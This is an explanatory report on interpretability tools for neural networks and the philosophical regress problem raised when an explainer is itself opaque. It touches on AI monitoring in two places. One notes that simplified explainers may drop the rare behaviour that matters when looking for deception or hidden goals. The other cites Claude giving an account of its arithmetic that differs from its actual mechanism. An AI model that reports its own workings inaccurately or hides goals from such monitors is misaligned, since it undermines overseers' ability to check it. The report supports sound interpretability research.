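# The regress problem in interpretability: when the tool that explains a neural network is itself opaque

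## Neural networks and the tools trained to explain them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what information a neural network holds at each stage and how it turns an input into an output. Much of the field now uses tools that are themselves trained models. For example, a researcher may train a second model on a language model's internal numbers and treat its output as an account of what the language model represents. In this report, the *subject* is the network under study and the *explainer* is the trained tool. Explainers range from a single weighted sum to a complete language model, and the large ones are hard to understand for the same reasons the subject is.

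### Inside a transformer

Most networks studied in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the noun "it" refers to. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear rule (commonly, setting negative values to zero) and multiplies the result by a second table.

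Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its result to what is already there:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after attention adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token's numbers plus everything the layers have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that this lets a researcher split the computation into separate contributions. The numbers a network holds at one layer, for one position, are called an *activation*, and nearly every explainer starts from activations.

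Neural networks are hard to read because nobody wrote them directly. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of weights to improve the network's predictions. The resulting strategies "arrive inscrutable to us", according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The weights are unlabelled numbers, without the variable names and comments found in an ordinary program.

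Many of a network's neurons, the individual numbers it computes, respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret the network one neuron at a time. A neuron would have a clear meaning if it rose at the word "blue", stayed near zero elsewhere, and pushed the output towards blue things when someone raised it by hand. One explanation for the mixed responses is superposition. On this account, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a *direction*, a fixed pattern spread over the whole list of neurons, and lets the patterns overlap. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to mixed concepts without it. With or without superposition, researchers need to find units that do carry a single meaning. A unit that they take to stand for one concept,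 often a direction, is called a *feature*, and they usually look for features by training a tool to find them.

### Probes

The simplest explainer is the linear probe. It takes in one activation and puts out a guess about a property that the researcher picked beforehand, say whether a film review is favourable:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and $g$ converts the sum into a prediction. Training minimises the prediction error on labelled examples. A lender's scorecard works the same way, adding up points for income and years at one address and comparing the total with a threshold. Because the probe only computes a weighted sum, it can do little computation of its own. Even so, a successful probe establishes only that the information is available in the activation, and the subject may never use it.

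A multi-layer probe has the same input, output and training error, with a hidden layer in between:

$$\hat{y} = g\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

The nonlinear rule $\sigma$ lets a multi-layer probe compute functions that no scorecard can. For example, a stairwell light with a switch on each of two floors may be on when exactly one switch is up. A scorecard cannot predict the light from the switches, because whether one switch counts for or against "light on" depends on the position of the other. The range of functions that an explainer can learn is its *expressiveness*, or capacity. High capacity makes a probe's success harder to interpret. A multi-layer probe that correctly outputs "light on" may have picked up a number in the subject that records the light, or the subject may hold only the two switch positions and the probe may have computed the answer from them.

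### Sparse dictionaries

Probes can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in an activation $h$, re-expresses it as a short list of active features $z$ from a large learned dictionary, and puts out a rebuilt activation $D(z)$. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

where $E$ is the encoder that picks the features and $D$ is the decoder that adds them up. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the total strength of the features in use, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. A paint shop is a fair comparison: thousands of pigments on the shelf, three or four in any one tin. The features come out of training without names. A person, or more often now another language model, looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and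 writes a label for it.

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network and leaves out the step that produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, went after the step. Their transcoder takes in what enters an MLP and puts out a prediction of what leaves it, again by way of a few active features. Only the target in the training objective changes:

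$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

A good transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP. In a transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, one feature responds most to word endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it seems to detect Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on another small model, they could make sense of 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features, so changing the target did not make the features harder to understand. But a transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, like the MLP it replaces, only wider and with fewer units active at once.

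The cross-layer transcoder does this for the whole network. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built for *Circuit Tracing* (2025), each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ holds the features active at layer $k$. Training minimises the squared gap between predicted and real MLP outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps the features sparse. In office terms, someone writes a memo once and circulates it to every later department, where a chain of ordinary transcoders would have each department retype it. The saving makes the resulting diagrams much simpler, and the tool much larger. A network of $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ separate tables of output weights, which comes to 820 for a network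 of forty layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 30 million features.

A crosscoder takes in activations from several layers at once, forms one shared list of features, and puts out a rebuilt activation for each layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_\ell$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), who introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, count a feature as the same one if it is active on the same inputs, even when its direction changes from layer to layer. Researchers also train crosscoders on activations from two versions of a model, before and after further training, to see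 which features are new.

The tools in the middle of this ordering are only loosely ranked by expressiveness. From the sparse autoencoder to the crosscoder, they perform nearly the same computation: a matrix multiplication, a threshold, and another matrix multiplication. The later tools cover more of the network and use more weights to do so. A probe with enough hidden layers can compute things that no sparse autoencoder can.

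### Explainers that answer in words

With the verbalizer the jump in capacity is real, because a verbalizer is a whole language model. The best-known kind is the activation oracle, from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. It takes in one or more activations along with a question in English, and puts out an answer in English. The question comes with placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add the subject's activation $v$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h$, near the start of its computation:

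$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction rescales $v$ to the same length as the list already there. The oracle then runs like any other language model. Given activations from a film review and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?", it outputs yes or no. A linear probe could also do this, but unlike the oracle, it would need retraining for each new question.

Training minimises the error in predicting the words of a known correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three types: questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the point the activation came from. The researchers can look up all the answers in the text.

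For much of what an activation might encode there is no such answer key, which is the problem that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets out to get around. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, pairs a verbalizer with a second language model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer takes in an activation and puts out a description. The reconstructor takes in only the description and puts out an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to minimise the average of

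$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\|^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. It is like describing a photograph over the telephone to a friend who has to draw it, and judging the description by the drawing. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for guessing the average activation every time and 1 for a perfect rebuild; their trained NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

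*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder as using ordinary English in place of a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary. But the formula contains no term for English or truth, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in it forces the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep the text readable by first training both halves of the autoencoder on summaries of the source text, and by adding a penalty during the main training.

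### Intervention

Everything so far learns from patterns in recorded numbers, and a pattern can be present without doing any work. To find out whether the subject relies on something, researchers intervene: they change an activation, let the rest of the computation run as normal, and watch the output. With $M$ for some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer, the effect of replacing activation $h$ with $\tilde{h}$ on input $x$ is

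$$M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[h\leftarrow\tilde{h}]})\big)$$

When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin, and their tools showed that features for Texas were active before it produced the answer. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer became Sacramento. If Claude had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, there would have been no intermediate step to change. The researchers made the change inside Claude itself, so the result is evidence about Claude regardless of how they came to suspect that Texas was involved.

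### The same output by another method

Intervention matters here because matching outputs don't show that two systems use the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) distinguishes a function, which is a pairing of inputs with outputs, from the algorithms that compute it. Quicksort and mergesort are different algorithms for the same function because they always return the same sorted list.

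Mergesort and quicksort both turn the list 4, 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4. Mergesort sorts each half, giving 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks an item, say 3, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after, giving 2, 1, 3, 4, and then sorts each side the same way. Because the finished lists are identical, comparing them can't show which algorithm was used.

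If we stop each method halfway, swap the first two items, and let it continue, quicksort still returns the right list because it has yet to sort the side containing those items. Mergesort relies on its halves already being in order, so it returns 1, 3, 4, 2.

An explainer can produce the same outputs as a network through a different procedure, just as quicksort and mergesort produce the same sorted list through different steps. A model's description of itself can have the same problem. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which gives 95. Anthropic's researchers found that the model reached the same answer through two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other getting the last digit exactly.

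Ameisen and colleagues' method has the same gap. For a single prompt, they add corrections to the cross-layer transcoder so that the substitute network's outputs exactly equal the subject's, but they acknowledge that the two networks may still use different mechanisms. They therefore perturb both networks and compare the responses, which mostly agree. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the subject computes, beyond matching its outputs.

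How close a match has to be is partly a choice. Yanofsky concedes that it is subjective whether two programs are "essentially" the same. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on what it means for a simple model to describe a complicated one, gives an extreme example. It starts with a step-by-step model of bubble sort, a third sorting method, and merges steps until only the map from unsorted lists to sorted ones remains. At that level of detail, every correct sorting method is the same. A claim that an explainer is faithful therefore means little without a stated level of detail.

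A linear probe computes one weighted sum, so anyone can say what it does with its input. A tool with 30 million features has too many for anyone to read through, and a verbalizer is a second language model that usually begins as a copy of the network it is meant to explain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes explanations that draw on the verbalizer's own processing instead of the network's. Somewhere between the probe and the verbalizer, tools seem to become opaque enough to need an explanation of their own.

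## The regress argument, premise by premise

When a tool is too opaque to read, the natural next step is to build another tool that explains it. *Let us simplify before we try to explain*, a 2019 blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center, describes a researcher who has to defend her choice of explanation method, needs a model to explain that method, and continues "forever and ever in an infinite loop", though the post then acknowledges that this is an exaggeration.

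*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) makes the same point about medicine. In its example, algorithm A classifies skin cancers, and algorithm P is meant to show a doctor which properties of the mole led to the diagnosis. P produces an appealing heatmap, and the doctor believes it shows how A works. But for all the doctor knows, P is as opaque as A and may have ignored variables that matter. Someone now has to show that P is transparent, which is the same problem the doctor had with A.

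Applied to the tools that explain neural networks, the argument runs:

1. The subject is opaque.
2. The explainer is a learned function, and it is opaque too.
3. An opaque explainer's output is grounds for belief about the subject only if someone has explained the explainer.
4. That explanation comes from another opaque explainer, to which premise 3 applies again.

Therefore no explainer's output is ever grounds for belief.

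The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Write $G_0$ for "the first explainer's output is grounds for belief", $G_1$ for the same claim about the tool that explains it, and so on. The premises give

$$G_0 \Rightarrow G_1 \Rightarrow G_2 \Rightarrow \cdots$$

and every claim in that chain could be true at once. To conclude that they are all false, we need a further assumption: that a chain of grounds which never ends supplies no grounds at all. Philosophers have argued about that since antiquity. The numbered premises have problems of their own, and some of these come from running three different questions together.

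### Understanding, relying, interpreting

Someone can ask how an explainer works inside, whether to rely on it, or what its output means, and each question can start a regress.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder reports that feature 9,341 is active. To *interpret* that, someone has to say what feature 9,341 stands for. If a language model labels it "Polish surnames", someone must then ask whether the label means the names themselves or just the ending "-owsky". To *understand* the tool, someone has to trace how its weights turned this activation into this feature. To *rely* on it, someone needs a reason to think the subject really has the features the tool reports.

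An answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. Anyone can follow a linear probe's weighted sum, and the researcher decided in advance what its output means, but researchers still shouldn't rely on the probe until they have tested it on new examples. An activation oracle answers in plain English, but its answers come from an entire language model whose computation nobody can follow.

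Durán and Jongsma begin their passage by asking what reason the doctor has to believe P's heatmap, which is a question about reliance. By the end they require P to be transparent, which is about understanding. Premise 3 connects the two. Without it, a regress of understanding may be harmless, just as a parent's first answer can still be right when a child asks "why?" after every answer.

### Opaque to whom?

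Few people dispute premise 1. Fleisher (2022) adds in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that even if developers learned which properties of the world each part of a network tracks, those properties could be too complicated for a person to recognise.

Opacity is relative to a person, though. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) rework a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, so that a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result. In their example, a programmer who knows a computer's circuits writes a program that prints "hello world". The program is not opaque to her, because she can take the workings of each circuit as known.

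This matters for premise 2, which assumes that anything learned is opaque. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity and argues that each comes from a single property of the network. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* defines *training opacity* as experts being unable to say how the training data produced the weights, and *inference opacity* as their being unable to say why a given input leads to a given output. Inference opacity is what prevents a researcher from understanding why an explainer gave its answer. The same article attributes it to the number of parameters, so an explainer's parameter count is relevant to premise 2.

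### Counting the weights

Gemma-2-2B is a small language model from Google with about 2.6 billion weights. It has 26 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 2,304 numbers. Suppose that a researcher trains transcoders on it with 16,384 features per layer. One table of weights between an activation and the features has $2{,}304 \times 16{,}384$ entries, or about 37.7 million. A cross-layer transcoder needs 26 such tables to read from the layers and $26 \times 27 / 2 = 351$ to write to them:

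$$(26 + 351) \times 37.7\text{ million} \approx 14.2\text{ billion}$$

| Explainer for Gemma-2-2B | Weights | Size relative to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 2,305 | about a millionth |
| 26 separate transcoders, one per layer | 2.0 billion | about three quarters |
| Verbalizer that starts as a copy of the subject | 2.6 billion | the same |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 14.2 billion | about five and a half times |

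Premise 2 is plainly false of the linear probe. Judged by weight count, the cross-layer transcoder seems to fit the premise best. It is more than five times the size of the network it explains, so a sceptic could fairly ask what anyone gains by using it.

A large tool can be easier to inspect than a smaller one if its parts can be examined separately. The cross-layer transcoder has 425,984 features, and each gets its strength from one weighted sum of 2,304 numbers and a threshold, so the tool is in effect a very large collection of small probes. Training keeps most of the features off. If 50 were active in each layer, then 1,300 features, about 0.3% of the total, would account for the transcoder's entire output at one position in the text. A researcher could list them, pick one, and find out why it was active without looking at the other 425,983. A verbalizer has less than a fifth as many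 weights, but it uses nearly all of them in every answer, through one layer after another.

Sparsity is only a partial defence, because a list of 1,300 features is still long and somebody has to label them. The list also doesn't explain why training produced this dictionary rather than another, so training opacity remains. Premise 2 is therefore exaggerated but partly true for sparse tools. It is true for verbalizers, so anyone who wants to use a verbalizer's answers as evidence has to dispute a later premise.

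### Instruments that nobody understood

Premise 3 would have ruled out many scientific instruments for much of their history. In the 1740s, makers were already marking thermometers against freezing and boiling water, about a century before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. If a thermometer gives the same reading in every bucket of melting ice, we have some reason to trust it, even if we don't know how it works.

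Microscopes are a better comparison because they misled people as well as informing them. In *Microscopes*, a chapter on how scientists come to believe what an instrument shows, Hacking says that nobody understood how a microscope works until the physicist Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873. Before that, biologists rightly believed much of what they saw, on the basis of a mistaken theory. But they also made errors, and into the 1860s microscopists were arguing about globules that turned out to be artefacts of the instrument. The anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800, which Hacking considers perfectly sensible for the time.

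Microscopists separated the artefacts from the real structures mostly through practical work. Hacking's main example is a set of small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artefacts. The test was to fix slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, then photograph the same squares first with an electron microscope and then by fluorescence. The dots appeared in the same arrangement both times, and Skaer knew within five minutes of examining the pictures that he had been wrong. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost no physics in common, so it would be a preposterous coincidence for both to produce the same false dots.

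In another of Hacking's cases, physicists completely changed their theory of the instrument. They first thought that the field emission microscope showed something like the shadows of molecules, and later decided that it worked by diffraction. They still regarded the same pictures as correct.

So premise 3 is false as a general rule about instruments, but this doesn't show that it is false for explainers of neural networks. Two explainers trained on the same activations, towards the same objective, are much less independent than an electron beam and a fluorescent dye. Thermometer makers could test their instruments in ice, but interpretability researchers rarely have a network whose contents are known beforehand. Hacking also grants that designers of modern microscopes know in principle how the instruments will work, so his strongest evidence comes from the older instruments and from the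 one whose theory was wrong.

*Experience generalized* rejects Hacking's question of whether we "see" through a microscope, and argues that an observation gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection between the object and the reading. A verbalizer has such a connection, since the subject's activation goes into it and text comes out. But unlike a thermometer reading, the text also depends on what the verbalizer learned elsewhere about how sentences usually go, and a reader can't tell from the text whether a given word came from the activation or from that learning.

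### Reliability and its own regress

The thermometer example fits a general theory of knowledge called *reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. In Goldman's example, a good cup of coffee from a reliable espresso machine raises the odds of a good cup tomorrow, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

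Durán and Formanek adapt this to computer simulations, under the name *computational reliabilism*. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They offer four sources of evidence that it does:

- Verification and validation, which compare the program with its mathematical model and its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes to the structure of the model.
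- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert judgement, which they rate as weak on its own.

Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medical algorithms to escape the regress they describe. They ask whether A is reliable instead of requiring P to be transparent.

Durán and Formanek themselves raise the obvious objection that someone has to establish the reliability. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for example, may start from random arrangements of households. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results are worthless however good the rest of the program is. Trusting the simulation therefore requires a chain of reliable processes. Under Goldman's original theory, it is enough that the process is reliable, and the believer needs no further justification. Durán and Formanek find that unsatisfying because it leaves no role for the work scientists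 do to check their methods. They let a researcher rely on a simulation without justifying it step by step, but they require reasons for trusting the procedures used to establish its reliability. In a footnote, they ask where the chain ends and say they cannot answer.

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* presses the objection on practical grounds. People who act on a system's results cannot simply assume the results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A reliable process is not much use to them if nobody has any reason to think it is reliable.

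Reliabilism therefore replaces a regress of understanding with a regress of reliance. This is an improvement because evidence of reliability doesn't have to come from another explainer. We can check a thermometer by putting it in ice water, and we can check an explainer by intervening on the model it explains. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which anyone can see without understanding a transcoder.

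A good record also has to be on the right task. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) discusses a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was right about 95% of the time, but accuracy fell to 48% when Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, so the original score didn't come from fitting noise. Durán still denies that the output gives grounds to believe that a person is a criminal, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances and cannot be read from a face. The network's record shows only that it was reliable at reproducing the labels on those photographs.

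An explainer can fail in the same way. A transcoder's small error is evidence that it closely matches the MLP's outputs, but not that it computes them the way the MLP does.

Many users of explanation tools don't have that evidence. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, a small sample but one with direct experience of such methods. 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

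A weaker version of premise 3 still holds, namely that an explainer's output is grounds for belief only if someone has reason to think the explainer reliable on that kind of question. To reach the original conclusion, the argument would now need a new premise 4, that such reasons can come only from other opaque explainers, and the change from Austin to Sacramento is a counterexample to that premise.

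### A chain of shrinking explainers

Premise 4 is doubtful even in its original form, because the tool that explains an explainer can be simpler than the explainer. A researcher could train a smaller model to imitate the first, a smaller one still to imitate that, and continue until the last one is small enough to read. Starting from 10 billion weights and dividing by ten each time, it takes eight steps to get down to 100:

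$$10^{10} \to 10^{9} \to 10^{8} \to \cdots \to 10^{2}$$

Each step loses something. If every model keeps 90% of the fidelity of the one before, the amount left at the end is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

The 90% in this illustration is invented, and a model may not be able to keep that much fidelity with a tenth of the weights, especially in the last few steps. Multiplying also assumes that the errors are independent. If fidelity means the share of inputs on which a model agrees with its predecessor, the share that gets through all eight steps without an error could range from 20%, if each model errs on different inputs, to 90%, if they all err on the same ones. With independent errors, each step would have to keep about 98.7% for the whole chain to keep 90%.

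The average may also hide the rare cases, which matter most to a researcher looking for deception or a hidden goal. Small models would probably keep the common behaviour and drop these cases. A 100-weight summary could therefore be perfectly readable and still omit the behaviour the researcher is looking for.

Another option is to explain one decision at a time. Fleisher describes a widely used method called LIME, which takes a single input, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how the opaque model classifies each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In one case it showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The method gets from an opaque network to a readable formula in one step, but the formula doesn't explain how the network handles inputs very different from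 the original.

### Explanations as useful simplifications

It is debatable whether a 43% match, or a formula that holds only near one input, is still an explanation. Some critics say a separate explanation model is a rationalisation, a plausible story with no necessary connection to what the network did. One of these critics, Cynthia Rudin, would use readable models from the start. Fleisher reconstructs the objection in three steps: the explanation model computes a different function from the original, it sometimes gives different answers, and a model with both defects probably provides no significant understanding.

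Fleisher accepts the two defects and denies that they rule out understanding, because scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates a gas's pressure $P$ and volume $V$ to its quantity $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. It treats the molecules as if they had no effect on one another, which is false. Students who learn it still come to understand something about gases. By setting the interactions to zero, the law even tells them something useful, namely that under ordinary conditions the interactions hardly matter. LIME does much the same when it greys out the parts of a photograph that made little difference to the classification.

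This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect copy, but it helps some explainers more than others. Physicists can measure pressure and volume without using the gas law, so they know where it breaks down. Researchers often don't know where an explainer breaks down. The gas law is also deliberately false, and competent users know that. A transcoder that drops a few weak features simplifies in roughly the same way, but a verbalizer that adds a detail the subject never represented is making a mistake, and the reader gets no warning.

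Fleisher considers the worry that explanation models might be just-so stories. He replies that they should be held to the same tests as other scientific models, such as accurate prediction, and concedes that many current methods may not pass. LIME and another method, SHAP, often disagree about which features of an input mattered most.

### Ways for a chain of reasons to go

Even if a defender of the regress argument could repair all four premises, the conclusion would still depend on the assumption about endless chains. In the classical discussion, a chain of reasons can go on for ever, turn back on itself or stop, and each possibility has defenders who think it can justify a belief.

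Those who accept endless chains of reasons say that a person only needs to be able to give a further reason whenever someone asks for one. Interpretability researchers could always train another explainer to imitate the last, but a chain of imitations is a poor candidate for this kind of justification because fidelity can shrink at each step. If each explainer keeps 90% of the last one's fidelity, less than a tenth is left after 22 steps, and fidelity keeps falling towards zero as the chain grows.

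Mutual support is a better response. Hacking's defence of the microscope includes openly circular reasoning. He trusts what the microscope shows because the makers built the grid to look that way, and he trusts the makers because he can check the grid with a microscope. The circle is convincing because a dozen kinds of microscope, working on unrelated physical principles, all show the same grid. Agreement among explainers deserves trust to the extent that they could have disagreed. Two verbalizers that started as copies of one language model may well share its tendencies, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than the output of one.

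The last possibility is that the regress stops at something people can accept without a further explainer. The usual objection is that any stopping point is arbitrary. That objection mostly doesn't apply to an observed change in the subject's output, because even a sceptic about explainers can read the word "Sacramento". The linear probe also ends the regress of understanding, since anyone can inspect all 2,305 of its weights and follow the sum, but this doesn't tell us whether the answer was already in the subject's activation or whether the probe learned to work it out.

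## Whether a probe reads information out or computes it

### Two bits and whether they differ

Suppose an activation holds just two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and we want a probe to tell us whether they differ. This is the stairwell light from earlier, which is on when exactly one switch is up. A linear probe answers yes when $w_1a + w_2b + c$ is above zero. To get all four cases right, it would need

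$$w_1 + c > 0,\quad w_2 + c > 0,\quad c \le 0,\quad w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, so no choice of weights works. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. For example, $a + b - 0.5$ is wrong only when both bits are 1.

A probe with two hidden units gets all four:

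$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

This gives 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

In one sense the property was in the activation, because anyone who knows both bits knows whether they differ. But, as with the light, the two-unit probe would also score 100% on a subject that had compared the bits itself and stored the result as a third number, so a researcher can't tell from the score which kind of subject she has.

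Real activations hold thousands of numbers, and a large probe has far more to compute with. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers debated how to handle this, mostly through experiments on what grammatical information early language models encoded.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could do without relying on the model it was probing. They probed ELMo, a language model, and the probe's main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

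They then made up a second task with the same 45 tags. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might be a preposition throughout. ELMo can't have learned this scheme from reading English. A probe can only succeed by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task*, and define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

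| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. It also increased the number of weights from about 46,000 to more than a million. The small gain on real tags could therefore easily come from the probe's own computation. Even the linear probe memorised random tags well enough to get 71.2% of them right.

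Shrinking the one-layer probe to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6, and it still predicted 97.2% of the real tags correctly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the usual way to restrain a probe, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both multi-layer probes.

Hewitt and Liang also found a kind of mistake that looks like the two-bit problem in practice. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the multi-layer probe tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun, but the correct tag is singular. They suspect the probe picked up one signal for "plural" and another for "proper noun" and combined them itself. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

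On the harder task of finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and the probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might reasonably choose the larger probe here, because some of the grammar may be stored in a form that a simple probe can't read.

### What an unlimited probe measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and an activation containing the answer. They start by defining what an activation $R$ contains about a tag $T$ as their mutual information,

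$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty left once someone has seen the activation.

A trained probe can only underestimate this quantity. If $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average prediction error in bits, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

and a more accurate probe brings the two sides closer together. So a researcher who wants the true figure should use the best probe available, however large.

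Their next step is a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. For any function $c$,

$$I(T;R) \ge I\big(T;c(R)\big)$$

In words, nothing anyone computes from an activation can contain more information about the tag than the activation did. The theorem applies to the subject as well, so its activations can't contain more about grammar than the sentence $S$ it read. And if every sentence produces different activations, some function $g$ turns the activations back into the sentence. Writing $R$ for all the sentence's activations together,

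$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I\big(T;g(R)\big) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we knew that before training any probe. We would learn something about English from a perfect probe, but nothing specific to the network.

The assumption that different sentences give different activations has held up well. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for transformer language models before and after training. They also ran billions of tests on six models without finding two inputs that gave the same activations, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text. The proof has some conditions, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets them all and identifies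 computing the inverse efficiently as the remaining difficulty.

That difficulty matters a great deal because every real probe is limited. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT, an early transformer from Google, with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. By their theorem, BERT's activations can't contain less information than fastText's, yet for part-of-speech tags the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. They attribute this to limited training data, which is surely right, but it means that even their best probes were partly measuring how hard the information was to extract. They acknowledge that ease of extraction is a real and important property, but leave it to others to define.

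They also object to penalising probes for memorising. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising, even though people learn languages partly by memorising words.

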